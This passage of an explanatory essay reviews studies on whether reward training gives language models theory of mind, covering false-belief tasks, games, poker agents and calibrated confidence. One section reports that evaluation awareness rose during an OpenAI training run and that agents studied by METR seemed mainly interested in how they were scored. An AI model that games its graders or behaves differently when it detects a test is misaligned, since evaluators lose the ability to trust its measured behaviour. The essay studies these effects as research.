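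The original model probably had some of that skill before reward training. Zhong and colleagues took the reasoning that the reward-trained model wrote for each OpenToM question, removed the final answer and gave the rest to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The original model could often draw the right conclusion once it had the right steps, though in some cases the steps may have nearly stated the answer. Reward training reached 78.7% on OpenToM without written reasoning, compared with 89.1% with it. These results fit the researchers' view that reward teaches the model to use what it learned from text.

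A more basic limitation is that neither study tests the byproduct view, because both rewarded the model for matching a record someone had made of what each character believed. The reward conveyed labels about minds, so these models weren't goal-trained in the sense used here. The studies can show whether reward teaches theory of mind when that is the aim. Testing for a byproduct would mean rewarding a model for something else, such as solving equations or winning games, and checking its understanding of minds before and after.

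### Looking for a byproduct

Reasoning models come closer to this. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering, and the results have been particularly promising in mathematics and programming. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) examines whether such models also do better on theory of mind. It tests several of them, including Claude, whose thinking can be switched off.

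Claude answered the classic Sally-Anne questions perfectly both with and without thinking. On 14 newly written questions with small twists, it scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it identified the mistake and corrected its answer.

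de Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more reliable at finding the correct answer but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. They also cite earlier work which found that reward training mainly makes models better at finding answers that they could already produce. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 20% of attempts before reward training and 80% afterwards. This looks like a new ability, but ten attempts by the original model would include at least one correct answer $1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$ of the time. Comparing many attempts from before training with one from afterwards would help to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. The comparison with Claude can't do this, because Claude had already been through reward training whether its thinking was on or off.

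Thinking did not help with every twist. In another question, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is presumably in plain sight on the suitcase when he comes back. All five systems in the comparison failed both versions of this question. De Haan and colleagues think answering it requires picturing the scene, which may be hard for a model trained mainly on text. A model that has seen the original story many times would also be expected to make this mistake.

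Games provide a test that doesn't come with a familiar answer. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play hide-and-seek for 50 rounds. In each round, both players choose one of two actions; the seeker gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Their experiments included a model trained by reinforcement learning on recorded games. These were its average scores per match in new games, where random play would average zero:

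| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an action after winning, switches after losing | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A score of 38.3 means winning about 88% of rounds. The model could exploit an opponent with a simple habit, but it roughly broke even against an opponent that reasoned about it, and it lost to GPT-5.4. Reward may have taught the model to spot that one habit, but without a matching result from before the training, even this gain could have come partly from elsewhere.

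GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about its opponent's beliefs than at inferring those beliefs from play. Some of the opponents were programs with explicit beliefs about the other player, so Xie and colleagues could check GPT-5.4's estimates of those beliefs directly. In one experiment, its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. In another, when GPT-5.4 was told what the opponent believed, the share of its decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. That result comes from only 54 decisions in six matches, but the improvement is large.

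### How current models handle beliefs

Many discussions of theory of mind in language models still rely on older systems. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its method is still useful because it tests for a single causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, whether or not it resembles a human one.

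In the first task, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open, given what he liked and what he believed was inside. Crossing the room makes sense only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, although always answering "box" would have been right 85% of the time.

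The second task had the same structure, but the character chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and another starting in 90. Film genres replaced the fruit, and waiting replaced walking. If GPT-4o used one general model of people, its predictions for matching cases should have been nearly identical, but their correlation was only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. Some difference is reasonable, since waiting an extra 85 minutes may put people off more than a short walk, but that can hardly explain such a weak correlation for desires.

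Muchovej and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's predictions with its own explanations. If the model explains a character's walk to the basket by saying that he likes apples, it should predict the same walk when told that he likes apples and nothing else has changed. GPT-4o often failed to do this. The failures show that its predictions and explanations are inconsistent, but not that they are unrelated, as the researchers conclude. Causal experiments on language models have also produced suggestive evidence that theory of mind shares some mechanisms with working out what a speaker means, though a model could still apply shared mechanisms unreliably.

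More recent models can do things that are hard to explain as repeating familiar answers. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test by asking models to *produce* beliefs. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't talk to them. To make Olivia believe wrongly that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, it could put the clock there while she watches, send her out and then remove it.

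GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. It was about as good at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of producing a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of answering the corresponding questions correctly. GPT-5's results are evidence that it can use what it knows about seeing and believing flexibly, because producing a false belief requires turning that knowledge into a plan. However, its success varied more than people's did between settings such as a hospital and a hotel, even though the setting shouldn't matter. The characters in the tasks also only watched and followed directions.

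Longer chains of belief remain difficult for language models. You et al. wrote questions in which every added belief depends on a different event, and asked four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to answer directly. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% for one belief to 20.0% for four. GPT-6 Sol did best, falling from 92.0% to 32.5%. In a small pilot, people answered 6.7% of the four-belief questions correctly, although they weren't allowed to reread the stories. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ordinary human theory of mind.

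When models were wrong, they had often used evidence for a shorter chain of beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and ignored the rest. You et al. then had each model convert a story into a list of who observed each event and who knew that they had. An ordinary computer program worked out the nested beliefs from the list. This raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on fourth-order questions to 76%, from 42% when it reasoned step by step in words. So the model could extract much of the necessary information but often failed to combine it. In the hide-and-seek game, extracting the information was the difficult part, perhaps because a record of moves doesn't state what anyone saw or thought.

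None of these studies compares a model before and after reward training, so they can't show how much of GPT-5's success came from it. They do show that a 7-billion-parameter model or GPT-4o is a poor basis for judging what reward training can add.

### Poker players with notebooks

The poker agents in *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) received no additional training. Three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another. Across 20 runs, the study varied whether the agents could keep written notes between hands and whether they received a guide to poker strategy, with five runs for each combination.

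Agents with notes began by labelling opponents as aggressive or cautious, and later wrote conditional predictions about how opponents would respond to a bet. Some wrote about how an opponent saw the agent itself. Every run without notes scored zero on a scale of how sophisticated these models of opponents were, and the strategy guide made little difference. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour.

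The contrast is less impressive than it sounds. Other language models scored the agents by reading their notes, so an agent without notes may have scored zero because there was nothing to read. Lin and Hou acknowledge that permission to keep notes may also have encouraged agents to think about their opponents. The other agents were told not to write files. A better control would let agents write reflections and then delete them before the next hand.

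The agents' play provides more independent evidence. Those with notes and the strategy guide followed a standard cautious but aggressive strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those with the guide alone. The agents with notes therefore seem to have acted on them, but it isn't clear that the notes were right. Of 56 labels describing how an opponent differed from the others, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. More emphatic labels did tend to describe opponents who differed more from the average, with a correlation of 0.36. All the players were copies of one model, so there may not have been many differences to find.

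The agents' weights didn't change during the games, so they were using abilities they already had, and the experiment can't show that winning teaches an agent to model opponents. Even the agents without the strategy guide had almost certainly trained on text about poker, including advice on reading other players. The experiment does suggest that a language model needs somewhere to keep evidence about an opponent before it can use those abilities over many hands. Repeating the experiment with the same model from before its reward training would show whether that training had contributed anything.

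### Reasoning about evaluators

A language model in training regularly deals with one other party, whoever or whatever decides its reward. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one OpenAI training run. Most of the studies above lack this kind of before-and-after comparison, and the training presumably wasn't meant to teach evaluation awareness.

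Reward could plausibly have this effect. A model that works out what a grader rewards will often get more reward than one that simply follows the task as stated, and the benefit is greater if graders differ between tasks. In the terms of the cook example, the value of knowing one's partner is high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise found that the OpenAI agents it investigated in August seemed mainly interested in how they were being scored.

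The increase has other possible explanations. Pretraining text contains plenty of discussion of AI tests, so reward training may only have made the model more likely to bring them up. Longer reasoning also creates more opportunities to mention a test. If each passage has an independent 2% chance of mentioning one, about 20% of answers that are 11 passages long will do so. Researchers could check for this effect of length by comparing reasoning of equal length from before and after training.

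A model can also recognise a test without understanding what the tester intends. Claude recognised the story of Adu and the flower as a false-belief test but still got it wrong, because it didn't consider why someone might have changed the story. A model that infers an evaluator's intentions should behave differently when those intentions change. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of the same programming task, with comments that suggest the evaluator cares about speed in one and readability in the other. The comments should never state the preference outright, since the model could then follow it as an instruction without inferring anything. If reward training on unrelated tasks made the model better at this, that would be good evidence that goal inference can be a byproduct of such training.

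### Being right and knowing how likely it is

A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration in predicting the next word. If a passage continues with "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40%, the model does best on the usual training objective by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers pushes it towards always giving the most likely answer. Suppose "left" is correct 60% of the time. A model that chooses "left" 60% of the time will be right in $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of cases, while a model that always chooses it will be right in 60%. Training therefore raises the model's probability of answering "left" towards 1, even though that answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

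The model could still *state* that it is 60% confident, but this reward gives it no reason to, because a correct answer earns the same whatever confidence it reports. Guessing is also always better than answering "I don't know", which earns nothing, even if the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. The agents trained on slot machines learned to take uncertainty into account because it affected which arm they should pull. Once this model has chosen the most likely answer, its uncertainty has no further effect on what it should do.

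Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that training on correctness alone often makes calibration worse. Their alternative has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer and subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2 .$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

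$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 ,$$

which is highest when $q=p$. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it reports 90%. With honest confidence, the average reward comes to $p^2$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. The form of the penalty also matters. Another standard way of scoring confidence, which also favours honesty, adds $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If this were added to a reward of 1 for being correct, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ at best, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues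 avoid this by using a penalty that can never exceed 1. They report that their method substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of question not used in training.

This model isn't goal-trained with respect to uncertainty, because part of its reward depends directly on its stated confidence. Ordinary consequences could achieve something similar. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $k$, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model should then answer only if

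$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $k=3$ it is 75%. Varying the stakes from one question to the next would require the model to estimate probabilities much more finely than a single fixed threshold does, even though nobody ever asks it how confident it is.
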